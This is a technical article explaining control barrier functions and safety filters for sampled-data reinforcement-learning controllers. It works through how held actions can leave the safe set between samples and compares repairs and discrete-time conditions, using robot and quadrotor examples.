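# Barrier conditions at fixed time steps: safety at and between samples in reinforcement learning

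## Barrier functions, safety filters and fixed time steps

A control barrier function (CBF) helps keep a machine, such as a car or a walking robot, out of states that its designers consider dangerous. It assigns every state a number, which is negative if the state is unsafe and zero or above if it is safe. An action passes the CBF's test if it does not make that number fall too fast. Control engineers developed the method in the 2010s for controllers that correct their actions continuously. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, have since adopted it. But a learned controller holds each action for a fixed interval, and the standard proof of safety does not cover what happens during that interval.

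### States, actions and the safe set

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, for instance the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. The action u is the list of numbers that the controller can set, such as motor torques or a commanded velocity. Most of the theory assumes control-affine dynamics:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x), the drift, is the motion of the state when the action is zero, and g(x) converts the action into motion. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action must enter linearly. Many mechanical systems have this form because forces and torques enter the equations of motion linearly.

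The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. For example, a robot rolls along a line towards a wall 10 metres from the origin. Its state is its position p, its action is its velocity u, and h = 10 − p is the distance left to the wall.

A set is forward invariant if a trajectory that starts in it never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, defines safety as forward invariance and contrasts it with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as a robot reaching its goal. A robot that never moves is safe in this sense, even though it never reaches its goal.

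### The continuous condition

Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system without actions keeps a set invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point. This condition is a poor guide for choosing actions because it doesn't restrict them in the interior. A controller built on it alone does nothing until the system reaches the boundary and then has to react at once. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that such control laws are discontinuous and may chatter. Some earlier barrier methods instead required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, so the robot could never move closer to the wall, even from 10 metres away.

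The 2017 paper takes a middle course. It allows h to fall, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero at the boundary: dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The linear choice, a constant α times h, is the most common one according to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026). With it, and with the dynamics written out, the continuous condition is

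L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

The two terms on the left are Lie derivatives, rates of change of h along a direction of motion. L_f h(x), the gradient of h multiplied by f(x), is the rate at which h changes through drift alone. L_g h(x), the gradient multiplied by g(x), is how much each component of the action adds to that rate. A function h is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality.

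For the robot and the wall, drift is zero and dh/dt = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(10 − p), a speed limit proportional to the remaining distance. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 10 metres per second from 10 metres away and up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away.

Why does this keep the robot off the wall? Multiply h by the growing factor e^(αt) and differentiate:

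d/dt [e^(αt) h(x(t))] = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so it never drops below its starting value h(x(0)). Dividing by the factor again gives a floor under h:

h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−αt) h(x(0))

If h starts at or above zero, the floor never falls below zero. The robot that starts 10 metres out with α = 1 per second is at least 3.7 metres from the wall after one second and at least about half a metre after three. A larger α lets the robot approach faster. At 5 per second, the floor after one second is only 7 centimetres. *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for forceful tasks, gives the same bound and states a condition on which it always depends: some action must continue to satisfy the constraint under the modelled dynamics.

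The argument requires the inequality to hold at every instant. If the inequality fails over any interval, the product can decrease then, and the lower bound is no longer guaranteed.

The bound also helps when h starts below zero. The right-hand side of the condition is then positive, so h has to rise and the state moves back towards the safe set. Ames and colleagues value this because noise and modelling errors can push a real machine slightly over the boundary.

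Their theorem assumes that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary and that the controller is Lipschitz continuous. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast its output can change relative to its input. The function 3x has the constant 3, while the square root of x has none near zero, where its slope grows without limit. A Lipschitz controller ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution from each starting state. Lipschitz constants also matter for held actions, because they limit how much the terms of the condition can change in a short time. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that the condition should also hold in some neighbourhood outside the safe set. Otherwise a trajectory could reach the boundary with dh/dt = 0 and enter states where nothing constrains it.

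The 2019 survey gives a converse for closed and bounded safe sets with a well-behaved boundary. If some control law keeps the set invariant, then h satisfies the barrier condition on the set for some decay function α, though not necessarily the linear one a designer has picked. When α is fixed in advance, the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and many safe trajectories violate it.

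### From the condition to a safety filter

At a given state, everything in the continuous condition is a known number except the action, and the action appears linearly. Writing a for L_g h(x), treated as a vector, and b for −αh(x) − L_f h(x), the condition becomes

a·u ≥ b

The actions that the condition permits form a half-space. If the action is a velocity in the plane, the permitted velocities are those on one side of a straight line.

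A safety filter exploits this. Some other controller proposes a nominal action u_nom, chosen for the task with no particular regard for safety, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to a·u ≥ b

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and fast solvers for it have long existed. It is easy to solve because it is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with u², and concave if the line never passes above the graph, as with −u². Linear functions are both. The difference matters when a constraint requires a function to be at least zero. With the concave function 4 − u², the allowed actions form one interval, from −2 to 2. With the convex function u² − 4, they form two separate pieces, and a solver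 that starts in one may never find the better answer in the other.

With a single constraint and no limits on the action, no solver is necessary. If the nominal action already satisfies a·u_nom ≥ b, the filter leaves it alone. If not, the answer is

u = u_nom + [(b − a·u_nom) / ‖a‖²] a

The correction points along a, because any change perpendicular to a would move the action further from the nominal one without helping to satisfy the constraint, and it is just long enough to reach the dividing line. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026), which applies such a filter to generative planning, derives its version of the formula with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that no free parameter remains once the nominal action and the permitted decay are fixed.

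Suppose a robot in the plane is 2 metres west of a wall, α is 1 per second, and the nominal velocity is 5 metres per second east and 3 north. Then a = (−1, 0) and b = −2. The nominal action gives a·u_nom = −5, which is 3 below b, so the formula subtracts 3 from the eastward speed. The filtered velocity is 2 metres per second east and 3 north, so the filter has reduced only the motion towards the wall.

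Real machines have motor limits, and the half-space may contain no action within them, which leaves the program without a solution. The simple formula also no longer applies when there are several constraints. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, extend it to any number of constraints by dividing the state space into regions according to which constraints bind, with one formula for each region, but the number of candidate regions grows combinatorially. They avoid solvers because reinforcement learning runs many simulated environments in parallel, and solving a quadratic program at every action step in all of them takes too much computation.

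The formula also divides by ‖a‖², so it breaks down where L_g h(x) = 0. This is common in robotics, because motors produce forces, and a force changes position only through velocity. The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears. For the robot that sets its own velocity, the distance to the wall has relative degree 1. For a car that sets its acceleration, the first derivative of the distance is minus the velocity, the acceleration appears only in the second, and the relative degree is 2. (In discrete time the count is of steps forward instead of derivatives.)

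One remedy is to choose a different h. In the survey's cruise-control example, h is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus a fixed headway time times the car's own speed. The speed responds to engine force at once, so this h has relative degree 1. Another is to define a second barrier function, dh/dt + αh, and constrain the action to keep it at or above zero. As long as it stays there, h obeys the continuous condition. Both functions must also be at or above zero at the start, which rules out a car that is close to the wall and moving fast, even though its distance is still positive.

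### One action per step

Reinforcement learning describes control as a sequence of decisions. At step k, an agent observes the state x_k, its policy selects an action u_k, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to increase the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. This description leaves out the time between decisions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone controller that acts every 0.03 seconds and so makes 1,000 decisions in a 30-second mission.

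A physical machine keeps moving between those decisions, and something must determine its action in the meantime. The usual answer is a zero-order hold, which keeps each action constant until the next sample:

u(t) = u_k for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T

A sampled-data system evolves continuously, but its action changes only at sample times, which are one sample period T apart. Integrating the dynamics from x_k over one period, with the action fixed at u_k, gives the next sampled state x_{k+1}. In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) call the map from x_k and u_k to x_{k+1} the exact map. They note that it can rarely be found in closed form, so designers usually work with a numerical approximation.

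Every digital controller, learned or not, holds each action until its next update. Ames and colleagues (2017) mention controllers based on quadratic programs that run at 200 to 1,000 updates per second on a bipedal robot and on scale-model cars. The humanoid walking policy that Yang, Werner and colleagues trained in *CBF-RL* (2025) runs at 50 updates per second, so it holds each action for 20 milliseconds, four to twenty times as long as those controllers do.

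The filter fits into this loop easily: at each sample the policy's output serves as the nominal action, and the machine holds the filtered action for one period. The filter, however, has checked the continuous condition only at x_k. As the state moves away from x_k, the same action may cease to satisfy it. One alternative is to constrain the next sampled state directly through the discrete-time condition, h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1−γ)h(x_k), where γ lies between 0 and 1, with 1 allowed and 0 excluded. The two decay rates correspond through γ = αT, and *HULK* sets its per-step gain in exactly this way. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning use the letter γ for the discount on later rewards, an unrelated quantity.)

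### Three claims about safety

Papers on sampled controllers describe their results as "safe" or "forward invariant" and may mean quite different things. Three claims need separating:

- **The continuous condition holds at the samples:** L_f h(x_k) + L_g h(x_k)u_k ≥ −αh(x_k) for every k.
- **The state is safe at the samples:** h(x_k) ≥ 0 for every k.
- **The state is safe at all times:** h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from the start onwards. This is inter-sample safety.

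Inter-sample safety implies safety at the samples, but no other implication among the three holds in general. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) state in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that satisfying the continuous condition only at the samples is not sufficient for safety.

Safe samples do not guarantee a safe path between them. A simulated drone that flies at 10 metres per second and checks for collisions every 20 milliseconds covers 20 centimetres between checks, so it can pass through a 10-centimetre wall without registering a collision.

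A machine can also be safe at all times while failing the continuous condition. The robot 2 metres from the wall, with its limit of 2 metres per second, might drive towards it at 5 metres per second for a tenth of a second and then stop. This breaks the condition, but the robot is still 1.5 metres from the wall. A count of violations in an experiment is therefore not a count of collisions.

Papers differ on when the state must be safe. Breeden and colleagues require it to stay in the safe set at every moment. Taylor and colleagues define forward invariance only at the sample times. They argue that conditions covering the whole interval between samples typically depend on system parameters that are hard to estimate, and that cautious estimates can make the controller very conservative. They add that at high sample rates, a violation between samples can be inconsequential or even undetectable.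 They aim for practical safety, meaning that for any chosen distance, however small, a short enough sample period keeps the sampled state within that distance of the safe set. Yang and colleagues also aim for invariance at the sample times, because a robot with a zero-order hold generally cannot apply the continuously varying actions that the original theorem assumes.

Whether a violation between samples matters depends on how far the machine travels during a hold. At 50 updates per second, a robot walking at 1 metre per second moves 2 centimetres during each hold, while a car at 30 metres per second moves 60 centimetres. Slightly enlarging the obstacle in the model can compensate for the robot's 2 centimetres.

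## How a held action leaves the safe set

The step of the continuous proof that a hold breaks is the inequality dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, which a filter that runs once per sample secures only at x_k. During the hold, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = L_f h(x(t)) + L_g h(x(t))u_k

which would have to stay at or above −αh(x(t)) for the proof to go through.

Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, treat the mismatch between the moving state and the held action as if it were a measurement error. At time t the machine applies the action that suits the state x(t) + e, where e = x_k − x(t) is the displacement back to the last sample. Suppose the controller has Lipschitz constant L_k and the norm of L_g h never exceeds λ. Then the continuous condition weakens to

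dh/dt ≥ −αh − L_k λ‖e‖

The error is zero at each sample and grows until the next one. If the state never moves faster than B, the error cannot exceed BT. So h cannot sink below −L_k λBT/α, because at that depth the term −αh has turned positive and makes up for the whole deficit. This is practical safety, with a depth that shrinks in proportion to the sample period. (The constants must also hold a little way outside the safe set, since the state may go there.)

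The bound permits a breach, and breaches occur in simulation. Bahati and colleagues simulate a 1,650-kilogram car with a target speed of 22 metres per second behind a vehicle travelling at 13.89 metres per second. Their h is the gap minus 1.8 times the square of the car's speed. When the car starts exactly on the boundary, it leaves the safe set at every sampling frequency they show.

A single constant such as L_k λB combines errors that have different causes and need different fixes. The permitted rate αh may shrink too quickly for the sampling interval. The gradient of h may change direction as the machine moves. Or the action may not appear in dh/dt at the sampled state, so the filter accepts any action.

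### A decay rate too steep for the step

Take the robot that sets its own velocity and drives straight at a wall. Its drift is zero and L_g h is −1 everywhere, so the only thing that changes during a hold is the speed limit. From a distance d the filter allows a closing speed of αd. If the robot uses all of it, its distance after τ seconds of the hold is

d(1 − ατ)

Under continuous control, a robot would slow down as it approached the wall and would never reach it. If the robot instead holds its initial speed, equal to α times its starting distance from the wall, it reaches the wall after 1/α seconds, whatever that distance is. If the next sample comes sooner, the robot has not yet reached the wall.

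With α = 15 per second, T = 0.1 seconds and d = 0.2 metres, the filter permits speeds up to 3 metres per second. A robot held at that limit satisfies the barrier condition at the sample, but it reaches the wall after 0.067 seconds and is 0.1 metres past it when the hold ends.

A real wall would stop the robot there. If the boundary is a line on the floor, h is now −0.1 and the filter requires a retreat of at least 1.5 metres per second. At that minimum speed, the robot ends the next hold 5 centimetres back inside. If the policy still commands full speed forwards, the filtered action then takes the robot 2.5 centimetres over the line again. Each hold multiplies h by 1 − αT, which is −0.5 here. The swings die out as long as αT is below 2. Above 2, they grow until the motors or the policy's commanded speed limits them.

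The safe range for this robot is therefore αT ≤ 1, the same restriction as γ ≤ 1 in the discrete-time condition.

Within that range, holding the action keeps the robot in the safe set but still violates the bound from the continuous-time proof. With α = 1 per second, a robot that starts 10 metres from the wall and drives towards it at the permitted 10 metres per second is 9 metres away after 0.1 seconds, which is 5 centimetres less than the proof's minimum of 9.05 metres.

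The decay function α(h) in a barrier condition can also be nonlinear, in which case the limit depends on the robot's position. At the full permitted speed, the robot covers a distance of α(h)T in one hold, so it stops short of the wall only if α(h) is below h/T. The square root of h is strictly increasing and zero at zero, as the theory requires, but with T = 0.1 it exceeds h/T whenever h is below 0.01. A robot 2.5 millimetres from the wall may then move at 5 centimetres per second, which takes it 5 millimetres before the next sample.

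A very small α makes the robot move slowly towards every boundary, including those it has good reason to approach. It can also leave the filter with no admissible action if the drift lowers h faster than α permits and the motors cannot compensate. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) therefore restricts α to an interval. The lower bound comes from the certificate that a safe action exists, and the upper bound comes from the sample period.

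### Curvature takes a little at every step

A wall is flat, and on flat boundaries the decay rate is the whole problem. Now let the robot choose its velocity v in the plane, so that dq/dt = v for its position q, and require it to stay inside a disc of radius 1 metre. With h = 1 − |q|², the continuous condition is

2q·v ≤ αh(q)

On the boundary h is zero, so the condition forbids any outward component of velocity and permits any tangential one. This works if the robot corrects its action continuously, because it can keep turning to follow the circle. But a robot that holds its velocity moves along the tangent line, which leaves the disc immediately.

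Expanding the square gives the value of h after one hold exactly:

h(q + Tv) = h(q) − 2Tq·v − T²|v|²

The continuous condition keeps the sum of the first two terms on the right at or above (1 − αT)h(q), but it does not constrain the last term, which can only reduce the total. A robot that starts on the boundary and moves tangentially at 2 metres per second for 0.1 seconds ends at a radius of √1.04, or about 1.0198 metres. A smaller α would not prevent this, because αh is zero on the boundary for every α.

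The filter responds to the two-centimetre overshoot by requiring dh/dt to be at least 0.04 per second, since h is −0.04 and α = 1. At that minimum rate, h would rise by 0.004 over the next hold. But if the robot is still travelling at 2 metres per second, curvature lowers h by another 0.04 in the same hold, ten times as much.

So the breach deepens. Suppose the constraint is active at every step and the filtered speed stays constant. Then

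h_{k+1} = (1 − αT)h_k − T²|v|²

and for αT below 1 the sequence settles where recovery and loss balance, at

h = −T|v|²/α

With the numbers above, this is −0.4, which corresponds to a radius of 1.183 metres. The robot ends up circling 18 centimetres outside the set, even though it satisfies the continuous condition at every sample. After one second, or ten holds, h is already −0.26.

Shortening the step helps less than the loss per hold suggests. For α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 metres per second:

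| Sample period (s) | Loss of h per hold | Settled h | Settled radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.4 | 1.183 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.2 | 1.095 |
| 0.02 | 0.0016 | −0.08 | 1.039 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | −0.04 | 1.020 |

Cutting T by a factor of 10 cuts the loss per hold by a factor of 100, but there are then 10 times as many holds per second, so the second-order errors from each hold add up to a breach that is first order in T. The bound of Bahati and colleagues has the same form, proportional to T and inversely proportional to α, and so does the error term that Yang and colleagues derive for simulated training environments.

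A larger α moves the robot back toward the safe set faster, so the breach settles at a smaller value. At α = 10 per second and T = 0.1 seconds, αT is 1 and the breach settles at 0.04, the loss from one hold. Raising α further would cause the overshoot at the wall. No value of α removes the curvature loss, so removing it requires adding a margin to the barrier condition.

The robot moves in a straight line between samples. The safe set is a disc, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the whole path is safe if every sample is safe.

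### Where curvature helps

If a round obstacle of radius 1 metre replaces the disc, the robot must stay outside it, and h = |q|² − 1. Starting from the boundary, the same tangential hold at 2 metres per second again ends at a radius of 1.0198 metres, but the robot is now 2 centimetres clear of the obstacle.

This holds for every convex h, whether it is |q|² − 1 or the plain distance |q| − 1. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so for any time τ within the hold

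h(q + τv) ≥ h(q) + τ∇h(q)·v ≥ (1 − ατ)h(q)

The second step applies the continuous condition at the sample. If αT ≤ 1, the right-hand side stays nonnegative throughout the hold, and the next sample starts from a safe state. For this simple robot and a convex h, checking the continuous condition once per time step therefore ensures safety between samples without an added margin. The same holds for several round obstacles, provided each has its own constraint and some action satisfies all of them.

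Breeden and colleagues give a more general condition, with a margin computed from the second derivative of h along the motion. If no available action can make h curve downwards during the hold, the margin is zero and the condition reduces to the continuous one with α = γ/T.

The exception is useful because many robots must avoid roughly round obstacles. But it depends on how h curves along the path, and a convex h guarantees the right curvature only if the path is a straight line followed at constant speed. A car that turns or accelerates during the hold doesn't meet this condition.

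*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) gives an example in which a held action leaves the safe set. The robot is a unicycle, a vehicle that moves in the direction it faces, and its actions are a turning rate and a forward acceleration. It starts three radii from the centre of a round obstacle and has five seconds to reach a target on the far side. Acceleration affects the distance only through the velocity, so the filter constrains a second barrier function, dh/dt + 2h, instead of h itself. With a sample period of 0.1 seconds, the robot crosses the obstacle's boundary when its initial heading is 0 or 15 degrees from the line to the centre.

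The obstacle's h is still the convex |q|² − 1, but the function the filter constrains also contains the sine and cosine of the heading, and it can curve either way as the robot turns. Liu and colleagues attribute the severity of such breaches to the length of the sample period, the speed of the dynamics and the steepness of the barrier function.

At a heading of 0 degrees, the vehicle points straight at the centre of a round obstacle, and a small turn to either side does not change, to first order, how fast the gap closes. The turning rate therefore drops out of the condition, and the filter does not constrain steering at that instant.

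### Where the action drops out of the condition

The continuous condition restricts the action through the term L_g h(x)u. Where L_g h(x) = 0, that term is zero for every u, and the condition reduces to L_f h(x) ≥ −αh(x), which involves the drift but not the action. If this inequality holds, every action satisfies the condition and the filter returns the nominal action unchanged.

In principle, a continuous controller is safe even if the action is missing from the barrier condition at some instant, because the state moves on and the filter can constrain the action again an instant later. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a sampled filter certifies only the first instant of each hold. If the action is missing from the condition at that instant, whatever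 the policy proposes goes to the motors for a full step. The action has no immediate effect on h, but it still moves the state during that step.

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in the follow-up *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, work out one such step. A mass moves along a line with position p and velocity v, and the action u is its acceleration. The safe set is an ellipse in the plane of position and velocity. For the ellipse that they use in their simulation,

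h = 1 − p² − 2v²

L_g h is −4v, which vanishes whenever the mass is at rest. Place it at rest at p = −1, on the boundary. Then dh/dt is zero for every action, the condition reads 0 ≥ 0, and the filter accepts anything within the motor limits. After one hold,

h = T²u − T²(2 + T²/4)u²

For T = 0.1 seconds, h is at or above zero only if u lies between 0 and about 0.5. With u = −1, the mass moves outwards and h drops to −0.03. With u = +1, it moves back towards the centre but gains enough speed to leave the ellipse, and h is −0.01. The filter approves every acceleration the simulated motor allows, from −2 to 2, which is a range eight times as wide as the safe one.

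The loss in this example again comes from curvature and is proportional to T² and to the square of the action. In the disc example, the condition fixed the direction in which the robot could move, but here it doesn't restrict the action at all, so only the motor limits bound the loss. The filter also has no effect when L_g h is nonzero but so small that even the largest available action satisfies the inequality.

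For a large class of machines, no single smooth function h can avoid states where L_g h vanishes. In the follow-up, Brunke and colleagues extend an earlier proof to show that if g is constant and the safe set is closed and bounded, every level set of h contains at least one such state.

For a machine driven by forces, the boundary of the safe set runs parallel to the velocity axis at the state with the greatest position. A push along that axis doesn't change h to first order there, so L_g h is zero. This argument requires a direction in the state space that no action can push, which any force-driven machine has. The robot in the disc has no such direction, because it sets both components of its velocity, and its L_g h vanishes only at the centre.

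Some guarantees assume that this problem does not occur. For their version of a violation-free controller, Bahati and colleagues require the norm of L_g h to stay above some positive constant on the whole boundary. They reason that otherwise the drift alone determines how h changes. Their cruise-control example meets the requirement because the safe set is unbounded and L_g h is nonzero as long as the car is moving. A force-driven robot that has to stay within a bounded range of positions and velocities cannot meet it with one smooth h.

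Near such a state, the filter can also overcorrect. When the condition requires a correction there, its size grows without limit as the norm of L_g h approaches zero. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (2023) constructs two examples in which the smallest safe action jumps from one value to another, and in one of them it is also unbounded. A filter that passes every action at one sample and makes a very large correction at the next is likely to chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

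### Chattering at a thousand samples per second

In the first of their two papers, Brunke and colleagues show this on a linear model of a small quadrotor, fitted to flight data:

dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −0.09p + 0.10v + 18.09u

The safe set is the ellipse h = 1 − 1.31p² − 4v², and the decay rate is 1 per second. The nominal policy is a constant push of u = −0.1, which on its own drives the system out of the set. The sample period is 0.001 seconds, which is very short for a learned policy and one twentieth of the period of the humanoid controller that Yang and colleagues trained.

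The system still leaves the safe set despite the filter. The trajectory enters the region around v = 0, where L_g h vanishes, and the filtered action then jumps between −3.20 and 2.04. At its extreme, the filtered action pushes in the unsafe direction 32 times as hard as the unfiltered policy does.

In the model, L_g h is about −145v. Suppose h has slipped to −0.01 while the velocity is −0.001. Ignoring the drift, the condition requires −145vu ≥ 0.01, so u must be at least 0.069. Holding that push for one millisecond changes the velocity by 0.00125, taking it through zero to +0.00025. The condition now requires a push in the opposite direction, four times larger because the velocity is four times smaller. This push, about −0.28, returns the velocity to roughly −0.005. A continuous controller would have eased off as the velocity approached zero. The sampled controller overshoots, and its next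 push is larger the closer the velocity lands to zero.

A hardware test gave similar results. The team used a Crazyflie 2.1, a 33-gram quadrotor, and stabilised its attitude so that it could only rise and fall. The filter was meant to keep the quadrotor from sinking to the floor. The safe set was an ellipse around a height of 1.125 metres, which at zero velocity reached down to about 25 centimetres. The quadrotor hovered at 1.25 metres until the nominal policy reduced thrust by 5 per cent of the quadrotor's weight.

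The sample period here was 0.167 seconds, far longer than in the simulation. Brunke and colleagues note that holding an action for that long requires a less steep decay function. With the standard filter, the thrust correction chattered between −14 and +37 per cent of the quadrotor's weight, and the quadrotor left the safe set.

### Three repairs and what they cost

The same paper tries three remedies, all of which keep the quadratic program and add little computation at run time.

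One is a penalty that draws the filter towards a backup policy known to be safe. In place of the distance to the nominal action alone, the filter minimises

½‖u − u_nom‖² + (r / 2‖L_g h‖²) ‖u − u_safe‖²

where r sets the strength of the pull. As long as the barrier constraint is not binding, the result is a weighted average of the two actions. In the simulated system with r = 1, the backup has a weight of about half a per cent at a velocity of 0.1. At a velocity of 0.001 it has 98 per cent. Once the norm of L_g h falls to 10⁻⁸, the filter applies the backup outright, which avoids dividing by zero.

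With u = 0 as the backup, the simulated system did not chatter or leave the set. With r = 75, the quadrotor still chattered somewhat, between −0.16 and +2 per cent of the weight, but stayed inside the set.

The filter needs a backup policy that keeps the set invariant and also leads the system away from the states where L_g h vanishes. If the backup only keeps the set invariant, the system follows it forever. The quadrotor's backup has this weakness. It applies zero correction at zero velocity, so the filter keeps the quadrotor safe by leaving it hovering, whatever action the learned policy proposes next.

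Another remedy is to rotate or shift the ellipse, which also moves the line on which L_g h vanishes. Brunke and colleagues rotate the ellipse by 30 degrees in the plane of position and velocity. The simulated system then crosses the line during its first few steps, when the nominal action is still harmless, and comes to rest far from it. Neither the simulation nor the flight showed any chatter or violation.

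This repair takes more knowledge than the others. The designer has to find the states where L_g h vanishes, know that the policy is safe there, and check that the transformed function is still a valid barrier function, which the transformation does not guarantee. Knowing that the policy is safe in those states is hard when the policy is learned, because its behaviour in a given region is often uncertain. The rotation is also chosen for a particular starting state.

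The last remedy replaces the ellipse with a polygon. Each side is defined by a function h_i(x) = p_i·x + b_i with a constant gradient p_i, so if g is also constant, the designer can choose sides for which L_g h_i is nonzero everywhere. A seven-sided polygon kept the simulated system safe. On the quadrotor, a five-sided polygon stopped the chatter, but the quadrotor strayed slightly outside it for a few states before the filter brought it back. It never left the original ellipse. Brunke and colleagues suspect that either the inaccuracy of the model or the long sample period caused the quadrotor to stray.

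Straight sides can only enclose a convex set, and the polygon excluded a large, safe part of the ellipse. More sides would recover some of it but would add constraints to every program.

When a system has many dimensions, or its safe set changes during operation, finding where L_g h vanishes may be computationally infeasible. Brunke and colleagues recommend the penalty in these cases. That seems right for most learned controllers, though it relies more on the backup policy.

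In the follow-up, Brunke and colleagues again use several functions, but the safe set no longer has straight sides. It is the lens where two large ellipses overlap, one centred well above the lens in velocity and the other well below. Each ellipse has its own line where L_g h vanishes, but both lines lie outside the lens, so the action appears in both barrier conditions at every safe state.

A single ellipse on the mass with the controllable acceleration still produces chatter and violations at 10,000 samples per second, while the pair produces neither. On a quadrotor with a five-state nonlinear model and 60 samples per second, the single function again leads to oscillation and a breach, while the pair keeps the vehicle inside the safe set.

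These runs also show why the practical-safety bound does not help near such states. It contains the controller's Lipschitz constant L_k, which is very large for a chattering controller. For the single ellipse, Brunke and colleagues found no feasible margin that could cover the error, even at 10,000 samples per second. For the pair, a margin of less than 0.001 in h was enough at that rate. At 100 samples per second, the two-ellipse filter also had no solution with the margins their theorem requires. Without those margins, it behaved much as it had at 10,000 samples per second, but it no longer had a safety guarantee.

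## The discrete-time condition and what it guarantees

The continuous condition limits how fast h may fall at the moment of sampling. The discrete-time condition limits the value of h at the next sample instead:

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1−γ)h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Over one hold, h may fall by at most a fraction γ of its current value. The filter has to predict x_{k+1} from the current state and the proposed action, and an exact prediction includes the effect of curvature on h during the hold. If the robot on the edge of the disc moves tangentially at 2 metres per second for one hold, it ends with h = −0.04. The continuous condition allows that velocity, but the discrete-time condition rules it out for every γ and requires an added inward component of at least 0.2 metres per second. The discrete-time condition also restricts the mass at rest on the edge of its ellipse, where the continuous condition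 allows every action.

If the condition holds at every step, then

h(x_k) ≥ (1−γ)^k h(x_0)

The proof is by induction. At k = 0 the two sides are equal. Suppose the bound holds at step k. Since 1−γ is not negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality, so (1−γ)h(x_k) ≥ (1−γ)^(k+1) h(x_0). The condition keeps h(x_{k+1}) at or above the left-hand side, which gives the bound at step k+1. Therefore, if h starts at or above zero, it is at or above zero at every sample. The proof uses no derivatives, so h may have corners, as the distance to the nearest of several obstacles does.

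Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended barrier functions to discrete time to steer a bipedal robot among moving obstacles. They analysed two formulations, each based on a continuous-time counterpart. The first is the condition above, called "exponential" because, as Xu and Alrifaee (2025) explain in *High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, its lower bound is an exponential function of k. The second, called "reciprocal", limits the growth of a function such as 1/h, which becomes infinite at the boundary.

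Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, object that the reciprocal form cannot describe a state on the boundary or outside the set. A continuous trajectory could leave the set only by driving 1/h to infinity, but a sampled one can step over the boundary to a state where 1/h is negative, and a cap on the growth of 1/h does not by itself prevent this. The exponential form can handle a state outside the set. If h(x_0) is negative, the lower bound on h rises towards zero and the state returns to the set, at least in the limit.

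### What γ permits

At γ = 0 the condition would forbid any decrease in h, so a robot could never approach a wall. If γ is above 1, the factor 1−γ is negative, and the condition allows a safe state to be followed by an unsafe one. With γ = 1.5, a robot 20 centimetres from the line is allowed to end the hold 10 centimetres past it, the same overshoot that α = 15 per second and T = 0.1 seconds produced earlier.

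At γ = 1 the right-hand side is zero and the condition becomes h(x_{k+1}) ≥ 0. A robot 10 metres from the wall may then cover all 10 metres in one time step, provided it is not past the wall at the next sample. Outside the safe set, γ has the opposite effect, and γ = 1 is the strictest setting because the state must return to the set in one step.

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that smaller values of γ keep the state further from the boundary. In *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020) explain that when a controller plans several steps ahead, too small a γ may leave the robot with no action that satisfies the condition, while too large a γ may mean the condition has no effect on the plan. They compare this condition with a plain distance constraint,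 which corresponds to γ = 1 and does not restrict the robot until an obstacle is close enough for the planned path to reach it.

The exact counterpart of a continuous decay rate α is γ = 1 − e^(−αT), because a controller that satisfied the continuous condition throughout the hold would preserve at least the fraction e^(−αT) of h. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for nonlinear decay functions, in which the lower bound for h(x_{k+1}) is the solution of dy/dt = −α(y) after T seconds, starting from y = h(x_k). The usual γ = αT is a first-order approximation and slightly looser. For αT = 0.1, it lets h lose 10 per cent per step instead of 9.5. That difference accounts for the 5 centimetres by which the robot with the held action fell below the continuous-time bound. The gap is large at αT = 1, where the approximation gives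 γ = 1 and the exact value is 0.63.

### Sufficient for every γ, necessary only for γ = 1

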